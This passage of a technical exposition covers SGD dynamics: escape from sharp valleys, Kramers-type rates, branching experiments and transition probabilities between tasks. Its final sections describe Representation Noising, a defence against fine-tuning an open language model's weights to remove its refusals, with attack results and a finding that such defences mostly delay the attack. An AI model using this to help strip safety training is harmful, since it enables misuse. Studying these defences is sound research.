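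The two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² shows how training can survive there. At η = 0.5 the limit is 4, and the minimum at (2, 0.5) has a curvature of 4.25. Gradient descent that starts close to it overshoots by more and more. But each step also multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error w₁w₂ − 1. Overshooting therefore makes the two weights more similar in size, which lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below 4, the oscillation dies down and the network settles at a flatter minimum. Nothing in this process is random. (The example shows only how the curvature falls back. It doesn't explain why the curvature of real networks rises in the first place.)

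*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports this regime in a small transformer. Several of the largest curvatures were 5% to 14% above 2/η, yet training did not diverge. The curvature along the direction of the steps equaled 2/η.

The diffusion model can't describe training at the edge of stability, because it assumes that each step moves the weights only a little, and here they jump from one side of the valley to the other. Xu and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this regime either, because the modified loss requires reasonably stable training.

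Batch noise can lower the stability limit further. In the one-weight network with inputs of 1 and 3, the average curvature is 5, so full-batch training converges for learning rates up to 0.4. With a batch size of 1, the curvature is 9 on steps that use the input of 3, and SGD converges only up to about 0.26. At a learning rate of 0.3, full-batch training settles at w = 1, but SGD moves away from it even though the noise at that minimum is zero. SGD can thus leave a minimum because the curvature differs greatly between examples, and a single temperature doesn't describe this effect.

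## Escape from sharp valleys and the moment training commits

SGD can leave a valley even when its steps are small and stable, if a series of random errors carries the weights over a barrier. If sharp valleys are easier to leave than flat ones, training should move towards flat valleys over time. The predicted strength of this effect depends mostly on what one assumes about the noise. If real networks cross barriers at all, the evidence suggests that they do so early in training.

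### Kramers' escape rate

In 1940 Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle in a warm fluid takes to escape from a valley. For a single weight and uniform noise of level D, the average waiting time is about

(2π/√(h_a h_b)) · exp(ΔU/D)

Here ΔU is the height of the barrier above the bottom of the valley, h_a is the curvature at the bottom, and h_b is the size of the (negative) curvature at the top of the barrier. The derivation has three steps:

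1. Long before it escapes, the weight settles into the equilibrium distribution within its valley, a bell curve with variance D/h_a.
2. The probability density at the top of the barrier is lower than at the bottom by a factor of exp(−ΔU/D). This density and the curvature h_b determine how many runs cross per unit of time.
3. Dividing this flow by the total probability in the valley gives the escape rate, and the waiting time is its inverse.

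With D = 0.002, a barrier of 0.01 and curvatures of 1, escape takes about 19,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Doubling the barrier height raises this to 2.8 million steps. Also doubling the batch size, which halves D, raises it to 61 billion.

Curvature affects escape time much less than barrier height does. With the same barrier, making the valley 100 times sharper in one direction shortens the escape time by a factor of ten. Doing so in ten directions shortens it by a factor of 10¹⁰. This is also the ratio of the two valleys' probabilities at equilibrium, because the time runs spend in a valley is proportional to how long they take to leave it.

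The formula holds only when the barrier is several times higher than D, because otherwise the weight escapes before it has settled in the valley. It also assumes a single pass out of the valley. With several passes the escape rates add, so a thousand passes with equal rates shorten the escape time as much as lowering a single barrier by 6.9D. Large networks may have very many passes.

### Noise that follows the curvature

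Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, derived a much stronger preference for flat valleys. They assume that the covariance of the batch gradient near a minimum is H/B, so the noise level in a direction with curvature h is ηh/(2B). The average wait then becomes

(2π/h_b) · exp[(2BΔU/η) · (s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b)]

where both curvatures are measured along the escape path. The number s, between 0 and 1, depends on the path and sets how much the valley's curvature counts relative to that of the pass.

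With B = 50, η = 0.05, ΔU = 0.01, s = ½ and h_b = 1, the wait is 61 billion steps for a valley with curvature 1 and 7.5 million for one with curvature 10, a factor of about 8,100. Under uniform noise, the same difference in curvature would change the wait by a factor of only 3.2. Training escapes the sharper valley sooner because the noise there is stronger. In this example the factor can't exceed e¹⁰, or about 22,000, because the term for the pass remains however sharp the valley is.

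To test the formula, the researchers timed escapes on a standard test function and in very small networks, with 100 runs per setting. The logarithm of the waiting time depended on batch size, learning rate and sharpness as predicted. But they varied the sharpness by replacing the loss f(w) with f(√k·w), which multiplies every curvature by k. Apart from the scale of the weights, SGD on the new loss with learning rate η follows the same path as SGD on the old loss with learning rate kη. The sharpness test is therefore equivalent to the learning-rate test and doesn't compare a flat and a sharp valley in the same landscape.

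The assumption about the noise is also only partly right. In a small network trained on MNIST, the entries of the noise covariance and the Hessian had a correlation of up to 0.999. However, *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which shares its first author with the 2020 paper, points out that such comparisons had covered only the small eigenvalues. Xie, Tang and colleagues computed thousands of the largest ones and found that the noise sometimes differed from the Hessian by more than a factor of ten, even near minima. The sharpest directions matter most for escape, and an error in the assumed noise there changes the exponent of the waiting time. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) describes noise that grows more than proportionally with curvature, which would further strengthen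 the preference for flat valleys.

### Noise that shrinks with the loss

With the squared-error loss, the gradient for one example is the network's error on it times the gradient of the output. Halving all the errors therefore divides both the loss and the variance of the noise by four. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, built an escape theory on this. They approximate the noise covariance near a minimum w* as

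2U(w) H(w*)/B

which requires the size of an example's error to be uncorrelated with the gradient of its output. Because the noise fades as the loss falls, time effectively runs slower at low losses. Correcting for this turns the problem into one with noise of constant strength on the logarithm of the loss, and the wait becomes proportional to a power of the ratio between two losses:

(U_pass/U_valley)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

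Here h is the curvature of the valley along the escape path and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature.

With B = 10, η = 0.1, h = 10 and n = 10, the exponent is 6. If the loss is 0.1 in the valley and 0.2 at the pass, the ratio of the two losses contributes a factor of 64. If the losses are 0.01 and 0.11, the barrier is just as high, but the factor is 1.8 million. At a loss of zero there is no noise and the network never leaves, but Kramers' formula still predicts an escape. More curved directions (a larger n) make escape easier, and in this example a valley with 22 or more would be unstable.

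Mori and colleagues confirmed that the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, for networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. It was not proportional early on, because the output gradients were still changing. To test the predicted waiting time, they measured how long a network with ten hidden neurons took to first exceed a given loss. This should behave like an escape time, although the test did not involve barriers. The results followed a power law and matched the predicted exponents for n = 9. They chose that value to fit the data, but an independent estimate from the Hessian was about 10.

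### Noise with heavy tails

Under Kramers' formula, the time to escape a valley depends exponentially on the valley's depth but only as a power of its width. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban objected in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that this would make SGD favour deep valleys more than wide ones. They proposed that the noise has heavy tails, with the probability of a step longer than r falling only as 1/r^α for some α below 2. The noise then has infinite variance, and a single step can carry the weights out of a valley without climbing its side.

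In this theory, the waiting time is proportional to the valley's width raised to the power α and does not depend on the barrier's height. If one of two valleys is ten times as wide as the other and α is 1.1, the network is in the wide one 12.6 times as often. This preference is much weaker than the exponential one, but it does not require exponentially long waits.

Şimşekli and colleagues estimated α at between 1.0 and 1.2 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, well below the value of 2 for Gaussian noise. Larger batches hardly changed the estimate, which is suspicious because averaging more examples should make the noise closer to Gaussian. This is probably because they pooled the noise of all the weights into one sample. Suppose 99 weights have Gaussian noise of width 1 and one has Gaussian noise of width 100. The pooled sample seems to contain rare, enormous jumps, but these come from the one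 weight with wide noise and are normal for that weight.

In 2022, Xie and colleagues tested whether gradients follow a power law across the weights in one batch, and whether they do for a single weight across many batches. They froze a small convolutional network with 62,006 weights at its random starting values and drew 5,000 batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The gradients across all the weights fitted a power law in 82% of the batches. The gradients for a single weight across all the batches never fitted one. For 67% of the weights, the test did not reject a bell curve, and the remaining third fitted neither description. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also found light-tailed noise in its experiments, using four different methods.

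The distribution of the weights can have heavy tails even if the noise in each step doesn't. According to Mori and colleagues, *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) showed this for linear regression, where the noise gets stronger as the weights move away from the minimum. But if the noise in each step isn't heavy-tailed, the network still has to climb out of a valley, so this result doesn't support the idea that SGD jumps over barriers.

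### Branching off from a training run

None of these tests shows a network of practical size crossing from one valley to another during ordinary training. Şimşekli and colleagues note that earlier studies had not seen SGD cross barriers, except perhaps at the very beginning of training. In their own runs, accuracy dropped suddenly once early on and then recovered, but they couldn't tell whether the network had entered a new valley.

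Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used a branching experiment to look for crossings between valleys. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST using SGD, with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05, and saved its weights at various times. From each checkpoint, they continued training on the full dataset at every step, which removes batch noise. The network should then descend to the bottom of its current valley, so the endpoint identifies the valley.

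To decide whether two endpoints belong to the same valley, Yang and colleagues compared the test images that the endpoints misclassified. They divided the number of shared errors by the number of images that at least one endpoint got wrong. If two networks make 200 errors each and share 150, the similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work well, because swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights but not the function.

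Branches from early checkpoints led to endpoints with different errors, but after some point all branches led to endpoints with similar errors. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the earliest checkpoint after which every pair of endpoints has a similarity above a fixed threshold, and they report that the choice of threshold mattered little. In most settings, freezing came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

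On average over 20 runs, branches that started later reached flatter endpoints with lower test loss, up to the freezing time. After that, both changed more slowly. Flatness was defined as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Rescaling can change this measure, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it explains part of the increase in flatness during the noiseless descent, but they argue that it affects all branches alike.

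They then repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, training 20 networks per setting from the same initial weights. They multiplied the freezing time by the learning rate to express it in the diffusion model's time units instead of steps. This normalized freezing time increased with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. Settings with stronger noise also produced endpoints that were further apart and flatter on average.

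The benefit for accuracy is less clear. Test accuracy varied little across the grid, and the improvement Yang and colleagues report is in the best of the 20 runs. A wider spread of results tends to improve the best run even if the average stays the same. If the results are normally distributed, the best of 20 is typically 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so increasing the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points would raise the best result by about 0.19 points.

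### A model with two valleys

To explain why later freezing leads to flatter valleys, Yang and colleagues constructed a landscape with two directions. Moving along y represents progress in training, and x determines which of two valleys the weights are in. The valleys separate at x = 0 and are equally deep, so only their flatness can favour one over the other. As y increases, the barrier between them rises and both valleys become flatter. Their argument then runs as follows:

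1. The curvature across a valley is 2/f, where f is its flatness. The ratio of the flatter valley's f₁ to the sharper valley's f₂ is γ. For γ = 4, the flat valley has a quarter of the curvature, and its bottom lies twice as far from the ridge.
2. The noise follows the curvature, so a valley's noise level is 2Δ/f, where Δ is the overall strength. The flat valley is four times colder than the sharp one.
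3. At a fixed y, a run in the valley with flatness f takes a time that grows roughly as exp(ΔU·f/(2Δ)) to reach the ridge.
4. The ratio of the two waiting times gives the chance of being in the flat valley:

P = 1/(1 + γ^(−1/2) exp[ΔU(f₂ − f₁)/(2Δ)])

For γ = 4 and an exponent of −3, this is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 0.0498), or 0.98. If the noise is the same in both valleys, the result is γ/(1 + γ), or 0.80.

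The value of 0.80 is too high. Under uniform noise, the diffusion model settles into an equilibrium called a Gibbs distribution. In this equilibrium, a valley with a quarter of the curvature is twice as wide, so the odds of a run being in it are 2 to 1, a chance of 0.67. The calculation from waiting times gives odds of 4 to 1 because it treats every run that reaches the ridge as having crossed it, when a run on the ridge can fall to either side. The slope is twice as steep on the sharp side, so two thirds of the runs on the ridge fall into the sharp valley, whichever side they came from. This halves the odds, and the same correction applies when the noise follows the curvature.

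| Noise | Calculation | Odds of the flat valley | Chance of the flat valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Time to reach the ridge | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Uniform | Gibbs distribution | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Follows the curvature | Time to reach the ridge | 40 to 1 | 0.98 |
| Follows the curvature | Stationary distribution | about 20 to 1 | 0.95 |

Curvature-following noise still favours the flat valley after the correction. But the example is only an illustration, because an exponent of −3 means the barrier is no higher than the noise level in the sharp valley, and the waiting-time formula assumes the barrier is much higher.

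#### Why stronger noise helps

At a fixed y, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. Doubling Δ, for example, changes the exponent in the formula for P from −3 to −1.5 and lowers the chance of ending in the flat valley from 0.98 to 0.90. But stronger noise also keeps the network moving between the valleys for longer, so the network freezes at a larger y, where the barrier is higher and the difference between the valleys matters more. The formula therefore need not contradict the experiments.

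Yang and colleagues place the freezing point where escape from the sharp valley becomes too slow to keep up with the changing landscape. Inserting this point into the formula makes the term after "1 +" proportional to Δ^((1−γ)/2). For γ = 4, doubling the noise multiplies that term by 0.35, which raises the chance of ending in the flat valley from 0.98 to 0.99 instead of lowering it. In their simulations, with 2,000 runs per setting, more runs also ended in the flat valley when the noise was stronger. They suggest that a learning-rate or batch-size schedule is partly a way to control when a network commits to a valley.

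The model depends on features that Yang and colleagues built into it, especially the rising barrier and the flattening valleys, but not much on the exact form of the noise. They report the same qualitative behaviour whenever noise increases with curvature, so errors in the H/B assumption matter less here than in the 2020 formula.

They also argue that their mechanism works even when sharp valleys are stable, and both valleys in the model are stable. In the real networks, the mechanism is harder to separate from the effect of instability, because the learning rate and batch size also affect stability.

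### Are there barriers to cross?

Kramers' formula describes escape over a barrier along a single route, but a large network may also have a path around the barrier. For example, in a two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. The loss rises to 0.16 halfway along the straight line between them, which looks like a barrier, but it stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which also connects them.

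A loss barrier separates the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in this network, because every path between them crosses a region where w₁w₂ ≤ 0 and the loss is at least 0.5. Adding a second hidden neuron removes the barrier. The output is now w₁w₂ + v₁v₂, so w₁ and w₂ can gradually fall from 1 to 0 while v₁v₂ rises from 0 to 1, then continue to −1 while v₁v₂ returns to 0. The output stays at 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero.

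Researchers use the term mode connectivity for such low-loss paths between separately trained solutions. Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that the minima of deep networks are connected by essentially flat paths, as well as by paths that cross regions of high loss. In the MNIST study, separate runs from the same initial weights ended in distinct clusters, with barriers along the interpolation paths between them. A barrier on one path doesn't rule out a low-loss path elsewhere, as the example of the two-weight network shows.

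SGD won't necessarily follow a low-loss path. In their 2020 paper, Xie and colleagues argue that it hardly moves along an essentially flat path, because directions with no curvature also have no noise. If the network also fits every example, the noise vanishes in all directions. So a network could stop changing because the noise has vanished, even if no barrier surrounds it.

This allows another explanation for the freezing time. Networks with different errors could lie in different parts of one connected valley, and their errors could become similar simply because the weights move less and less. At the earliest checkpoints, the weights may also still be above the point where the valleys divide, where a small sideways push can change which valley they reach without any climb. The experiment gives good evidence that noise early in training affects which solution the network reaches and that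 this influence fades, but weaker evidence that the network climbs over barriers. Searching for curved low-loss paths between endpoints from before and after freezing would help to test whether it does.

#### From MNIST to language models

Yang and colleagues also report results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but none for a language model. Language models may behave differently because they often see each document only once and can't predict text perfectly, so their gradient noise doesn't vanish as it can when a network fits all of MNIST. They might keep moving between valleys for longer, until a falling learning rate reduces the noise. The small differences in accuracy on MNIST also don't indicate how much committing later would improve a larger model.

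Farid confirms a Kramers-type escape law in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, but for text generation, not training. A model that keeps repeating a phrase escapes the loop when random sampling picks a different token. The barrier is the gap between the logits of the repeated token and its closest competitor, and the sampling temperature takes the place of D. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the result is not evidence about valleys in the loss landscape.

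Repeating the branching experiment on a large language model would take an enormous amount of compute, because a single noiseless step requires the gradient on all the training text, which takes about as much compute as a whole one-pass training run. A smaller experiment could branch from checkpoints, lower the learning rate to nearly zero, and compare which tokens the resulting models predict wrongly. Some batch noise would remain, but the comparison could still show when the models begin to agree.

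## The probability of getting from one task's solution to another's

The escape theories are about valleys in a single loss landscape, but fine-tuning changes the landscape. Practitioners take a network that already solves one task, such as telling cats from dogs, and continue training it on another, such as outlining tumours in mammograms. The starting weights are a minimum for the old task but usually not for the new one. Fine-tuning sometimes works with little effort and sometimes fails, and practitioners mostly find out which by trying.

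In 2018, Achille and colleagues tried to predict the outcome by calculating the transition probability, which is the probability density of SGD getting from the first task's solution to the second's in a given time. Their formula has one factor that depends only on the two endpoints and another, called reachability, that depends on the paths between them. They connect the first factor to the information in the weights and to a distance between tasks.

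### The structure function of a task

To compare tasks, one first needs to know how much a network must store to solve each of them. For a dataset A and a fixed pre-distribution P, the structure function is

S_A(m) = the lowest E[L_A(w)] among all post-distributions Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ m

This is the smallest total loss that a network can reach if its weights hold at most m nats of information. In Kolmogorov's original version, m limits the length of the shortest program that computes the model.

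The curve is usually steep at first, because a simple model can classify the easy examples. Achille and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates airplanes from fireplaces by counting blue pixels. It needs little information and gets many photos right, but it fails on a fireplace painted blue. Once the weights have captured every pattern the examples share, the loss can fall further only if the network memorizes individual labels. Each additional nat in the weights then removes at most one nat of loss.

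The earlier example had 50,000 photos in ten classes and a rule that takes 10,000 nats to store. If the rule misses 1,000 labels that are random errors, it reduces the loss from 115,000 nats to about 7,100. Memorizing the errors takes about 7,100 more nats of information, so the curve reaches zero at about 17,100. If all the labels are random, the curve is a straight line that reaches zero only at 115,000. The slope of the curve corresponds to β, the weight on information in C_β.

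In 2019, Achille and colleagues approximated these curves for a convolutional network. The loss fell fastest for MNIST, followed by Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches their usual order of difficulty. With random labels, the loss fell slowly and almost linearly.

### The distance between tasks

The distance from task A to task B is the additional information that a network needs in order to solve both:

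d_β(A → B) = KL(Q_AB ‖ P) − KL(Q_A ‖ P)

Here Q_A is the best post-distribution for A at a given β, and Q_AB is the best one for the two datasets combined. Each input in the combined dataset is tagged with its task, because the correct label for the same photo may be "cat" in one task and "indoors" in the other.

This distance is deliberately asymmetric. Suppose recognizing 100 animal species takes 30,000 nats, including the 5,000 needed to tell cats from dogs. The distance from the cats-and-dogs task to the 100-species task is then 25,000 nats, while the distance in the other direction is zero. This fits the experience that fine-tuning from a complex task to a related simple one is easier than the reverse.

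The 2018 paper instead defines the distance as C_β(A ∪ B) − C_β(A), which also counts the loss that remains after training. The two definitions disagree when B consists of 50,000 random labels. At a β slightly above 1, the best network memorizes none of the labels, so the first distance is zero, while the 2018 distance is 115,000 nats because the labels stay unpredictable. The first definition is closer to the idea that distance measures how much has to be learned.

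Using Kolmogorov's measure of information, Achille and colleagues prove that a task is close to itself and that going through a third task never shortens the distance, in both cases up to a constant. They concede that the version computable for neural networks lacks several of these properties and is not a true distance. It can fail when data are repeated. At β = 1.5, memorizing a random label adds a penalty of 1.5 × 2.30 = 3.45 nats and reduces the loss by only 2.30. If every photo appears twice, the reduction is 4.60, so the best network memorizes all the labels. The distance from a dataset of 50,000 random labels to itself is therefore 115,000 nats.

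### Summing over training paths

The distance ignores how training gets from one solution to the other. To include this, Achille and colleagues use the diffusion model of SGD, with drift −∇U and equally strong noise D in all directions. (Their paper prints the drift as +∇U, but the results require the minus sign.) The transition probability is then a sum over all the paths that the weights could take from w₀ to w_f in time t:

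1. Divide the time into many short intervals of length τ. In each interval the weights move by −τ∇U plus Gaussian noise of variance 2Dτ. A particular move Δw therefore has a probability density proportional to exp(−‖Δw + τ∇U‖²/(4Dτ)).
2. Multiply these densities along a path. As the intervals shrink, the exponent becomes −∫ ‖ẇ + ∇U‖²/(4D) ds, where ẇ is the velocity of the weights. If one evaluates the slope at the midpoint of each move, converting densities of the noise into densities of the weights adds ½ ∫ ∇²U ds to the exponent. Here ∇²U is the sum of the curvatures.
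3. Expand the square. It contains the term 2ẇ·∇U, and ẇ·∇U is the rate at which the loss changes along the path. Its integral is U(w_f) − U(w₀) for every path between the two points.
4. Since this part is the same for all paths, take it out of the sum.

The result is

p(w_f, t | w₀) = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w₀)]/(2D)) · R

R = sum over paths of exp(−(1/2D) ∫ [½‖ẇ‖² + V(w)] ds)

V(w) = ½‖∇U‖² − D∇²U

The first factor depends only on the losses at the two ends. The second, R, is the reachability. It is larger if many paths require neither fast movement nor passing through steep regions.

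### A worked example

Suppose SGD moves a single weight from w = 2 to the minimum at w = 0, with loss U = w²/2 and D = 0.1. The loss falls from 2 to 0, so the first factor is exp(2/0.2) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, however long the move takes. The transition probability can be calculated exactly in this case, because the weight after time t has a normal distribution with mean 2e⁻ᵗ and variance D(1 − e⁻²ᵗ). Dividing the density at w = 0 by e¹⁰ gives the reachability.

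| Time | Steps at η = 0.05 | Density at w = 0 | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.000014 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 20 | 0.059 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 40 | 0.88 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 60 | 1.20 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unlimited | – | 1.26 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Between time 0.5 and time 3, reachability increases about 86,000-fold while the first factor stays the same. Without noise, the weight would still be at 1.21 at time 0.5, so noise has to move it the remaining 4.8 standard deviations.

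The most likely path that arrives by time 0.5 has to start at more than twice the speed of ordinary descent. It contributes e⁻²¹·⁶ to the sum, compared with e⁻¹⁰·⁰⁵ for the most likely path that takes time 3. Nearby paths and the curvature term multiply these numbers by 1.59 and 1.26. Achille and colleagues use this kind of approximation for real networks, where the full sum can't be computed. They assume that nearly all the probability lies close to a few most likely paths.

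#### Both directions

Reversing a path changes the sign of ẇ but not its square, and V depends only on position, so on a fixed landscape R is the same from w₀ to w_f as from w_f to w₀. In the example, the density for getting from 0 to 2 by time 0.5 is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is e²⁰ times smaller than in the downhill direction. The whole difference comes from the first factor, which is e⁻¹⁰ instead of e¹⁰.

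Fine-tuning from A to B uses B's loss, while fine-tuning from B to A uses A's, so reachability can differ between the two directions. Suppose task A has loss ½w² and solution 0, and task B has loss ½ · 9(w − 2)² and solution 2. By time 0.5, training on B has covered 99% of the distance from A's solution on average, while training on A has covered 39% of the way back. The probability density at the target is 3.7 going from A to B and 0.000014 going from B to A. The difference comes from the steepness of the two losses, and it would exist even if neither task contained more information than the other.

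#### Is the first factor an upper bound?

Achille and colleagues conclude that the first factor, which they call static, is an upper limit on the transition probability, and that the paths can only lower the probability from there. They don't prove this, and the one-weight bowl is a counterexample. A run that starts at the minimum has a density of 1.59 at the minimum after time 0.5. The loss is the same at both ends, so the first factor is 1 and the second, reachability, must be 1.59.

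The limit can't hold in general because the transition probability is a density. Measuring the weight in units ten times as large makes its density ten times as high but doesn't change the first factor. With 1,000 independent weights of this kind, the density at the minimum approaches 1.26¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰¹.

A large first factor doesn't mean that a task is easy to reach either. The first factor grows with the starting loss, but after enough time the density no longer depends on where the run started, so reachability has to shrink in proportion.

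### The curvature correction

The next step connects the transition probability to information in the weights. Consider a path along a coordinate u, and suppose the loss has a curvature b(u) in a sideways direction v:

U = a(u) + ½ b(u) v²

If the weights settle in the sideways direction much faster than they move along the path, v² averages D/b at each point. The average slope along the path is therefore a′ + ½b′ · D/b, which is the slope of

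U_eff = a(u) + (D/2) ln b(u)

So SGD behaves as if sharp regions had a higher loss. With several sideways directions, ln b becomes the log-determinant of the curvatures. In the earlier example, one of the two valleys had 100 times the curvature of the other in ten directions, which adds 5D ln 100, or about 23D, to its effective loss. The Gibbs distribution gave the same amount.

The 2018 paper prints this correction with both signs. The plus sign is right and agrees with the paper's own calculation of the probability along the path, although its coefficient is D instead of D/2. The minus sign would make sharp regions attractive. When b is constant, sideways fluctuations in a narrow valley reduce the probability by as much as the term −D∇²U in V, which favours high curvature, raises it. The minus sign may look plausible if only that term is considered.

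The correction can also remove a minimum. Suppose a(u) = ½u², and the curvature in k sideways directions falls off as e^(−u²) on either side of u = 0. Then U_eff is ½(1 − kD)u² plus a constant. With D = 0.002 and more than 500 sideways directions, u = 0 is no longer a minimum of U_eff, and the weights drift away from it even though the loss is lowest there.

With weight decay of strength γ, the effective loss becomes

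U_eff = U + ½γ‖w‖² + (D/2) ln det(H + γI)

where H is the Hessian of the average loss U. Up to an additive constant, this equals the Gaussian version of C_β/n if β = nD and the pre-distribution has variance D/γ. Achille and colleagues therefore argue that SGD limits the information in the weights without an explicit penalty.

The argument requires constant noise, but the noise in real networks often fades as they fit their data, and the penalty fades with it.

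### Tasks that are close but out of reach

If β is proportional to the noise level, lowering the learning rate during training also lowers the penalty on information. In their 2019 paper, Achille and colleagues describe this as moving slowly along the structure function. The network first learns the general pattern of a task, then adds details as the penalty falls.

Achille and colleagues prove that a method that takes only small steps can follow the best solution as β falls, provided that solution moves only a little each time. The method can fail when the best solution jumps. Suppose one solution has a loss of 1,000 nats and takes 100 nats to store, and another, far away, has a loss of 500 and takes 400. When β falls below 1.67, the second replaces the first as the solution with the lower C_β. A method that starts at the first solution may remain there, because nothing in between is better.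 They conjecture that training can reach a task's best solution when a continuous series of best solutions leads to it.

A small distance between two tasks does not guarantee that fine-tuning from one to the other will succeed. Achille and colleagues give the real-life example of a network that trains on slightly blurred images and can then fail to adapt to the sharp originals, even though the two tasks are intuitively close. They relate this failure to critical periods in animal development.

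### Convergence and fine-tuning times

For their experiments, Achille and colleagues turn the transition probability into an average convergence time τ by analogy with Kramers' rate:

1/τ = C exp(−ΔC_β/D)

Here C is a constant and ΔC_β is the change in complexity between the initial and final weights. They ignore the contribution of the paths. The 2018 paper reports four comparisons, which measure the time until the loss falls below a threshold:

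- **Random labels.** An AlexNet took longer to fit CIFAR-10 the more labels the researchers randomized. The predicted curve had the same trend, but they had fitted its coefficients, including D, to these data.
- **Batch size.** Changing the batch size, and with it D, changed the convergence time in line with the predicted trend.
- **Different datasets.** For each of several architectures, convergence time increased with the estimated complexity of the dataset. The constants that relate the two differed between architectures.
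- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers estimated distances between image datasets with a ResNet-18 and compared them with the time needed to fine-tune from one to the other. Larger distances generally went with longer times, and some pairs did not converge at all.

The fine-tuning distances are intuitive. CIFAR-100 is close to CIFAR-10 and to its own subsets of natural and artificial objects, and Fashion-MNIST is close to a copy of itself with inverted colours. Going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 is easier than going from MNIST to CIFAR-100. The paper labels these distances "reachability", but they come from C_β alone and don't measure the path factor R.

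The agreement is weak evidence for the formula. Harder datasets take longer to learn under many theories, and any reasonable measure of difficulty would probably show a similar trend. The formula also gives implausible training times at the real noise level. With β = nD, each additional nat of information in the weights multiplies the convergence time by e when the final loss is the same. A single additional random label, which adds 2.30 nats, would then make training take ten times as long. But Zhang and colleagues' networks memorized 50,000 random labels in a small multiple of the usual time. Fitting D can hide this discrepancy, but the fitted value no longer measures the noise of SGD.

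Kramers' theory describes climbing over a barrier, while much of ordinary training goes downhill. In the one-weight bowl, the average distance from the minimum shrinks as e⁻ᵗ at any noise level. But applied to the loss alone, the formula would make descent from w = 2 take 22,000 times as long at D = 0.2 as at D = 0.1, if C stays the same.

### Representation Noising

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) used the transition probability to design a defence for language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to comply. The defence, RepNoise, changes the weights before release so that this fine-tuning should take more steps than an attacker can run. The defender controls only the starting point of the transition, and tries to choose one that makes reaching harmful weights as unlikely as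 possible.

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

The first part preserves performance on harmless text. The last raises the loss on harmful answers, a method known as gradient ascent. The middle part pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, so that they contain less information from which later training could rebuild the behaviour. (Here α and β are just weights for the terms, unrelated to the β in C_β.)

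#### What the simplified formula leaves out

Rosati and colleagues simplify the transition probability by removing the noise level D from both factors and setting the curvature term in V to zero. In the path factor, they keep only the gradient and do not square it. They acknowledge that the curvature term could matter a great deal, but leave it to later work because it requires the Hessian.

Without D, the formula doesn't include how the balance between the endpoints and the paths depends on batch size or learning rate. The proof that RepNoise lowers the transition probability has a more serious problem. The first factor, exp(−[final loss − starting loss]), gets larger when the starting loss on harmful text rises, which favours the attacker, but the proof treats a higher starting loss as making both factors less favourable. Its claim about the paths also depends on a higher loss meaning larger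 gradients, which isn't true on a plateau.

In the full formula for the bowl with one weight, starting at w = 3 instead of w = 2 multiplies the first factor by about 270,000. Reachability falls by much more, so the density at the minimum is two million times lower at time 0.5. By time 3 it is only 6% lower, so starting farther uphill delays the arrival but hardly affects where the run ends.

#### Results

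Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with 7 billion weights, using six harmful fine-tuning runs of different strengths. A separate classifier scored how harmful the answers were on average.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Range of scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.24 | 0.38–0.77 |
| Gradient ascent with the harmless-text term | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
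| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

RepNoise had little effect on ordinary benchmark performance. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. The noise term provided most of the protection, since the versions without it failed in the stronger runs.

The effect also depended on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten or so layers fixed while applying the defence, the score in the mildest run was 0.73 instead of 0.08. Simple classifiers that took the activations as input were also worse at recognizing harmful text in the defended model. These results support the idea that removing information throughout the network makes the behaviour harder to relearn, but they don't test the transition formula, because the researchers never calculated either of its factors.

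Defences of this kind have mostly delayed harmful fine-tuning instead of preventing it, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found in *A Few Steps Further* (2026).

#### Counting steps without a sum over paths

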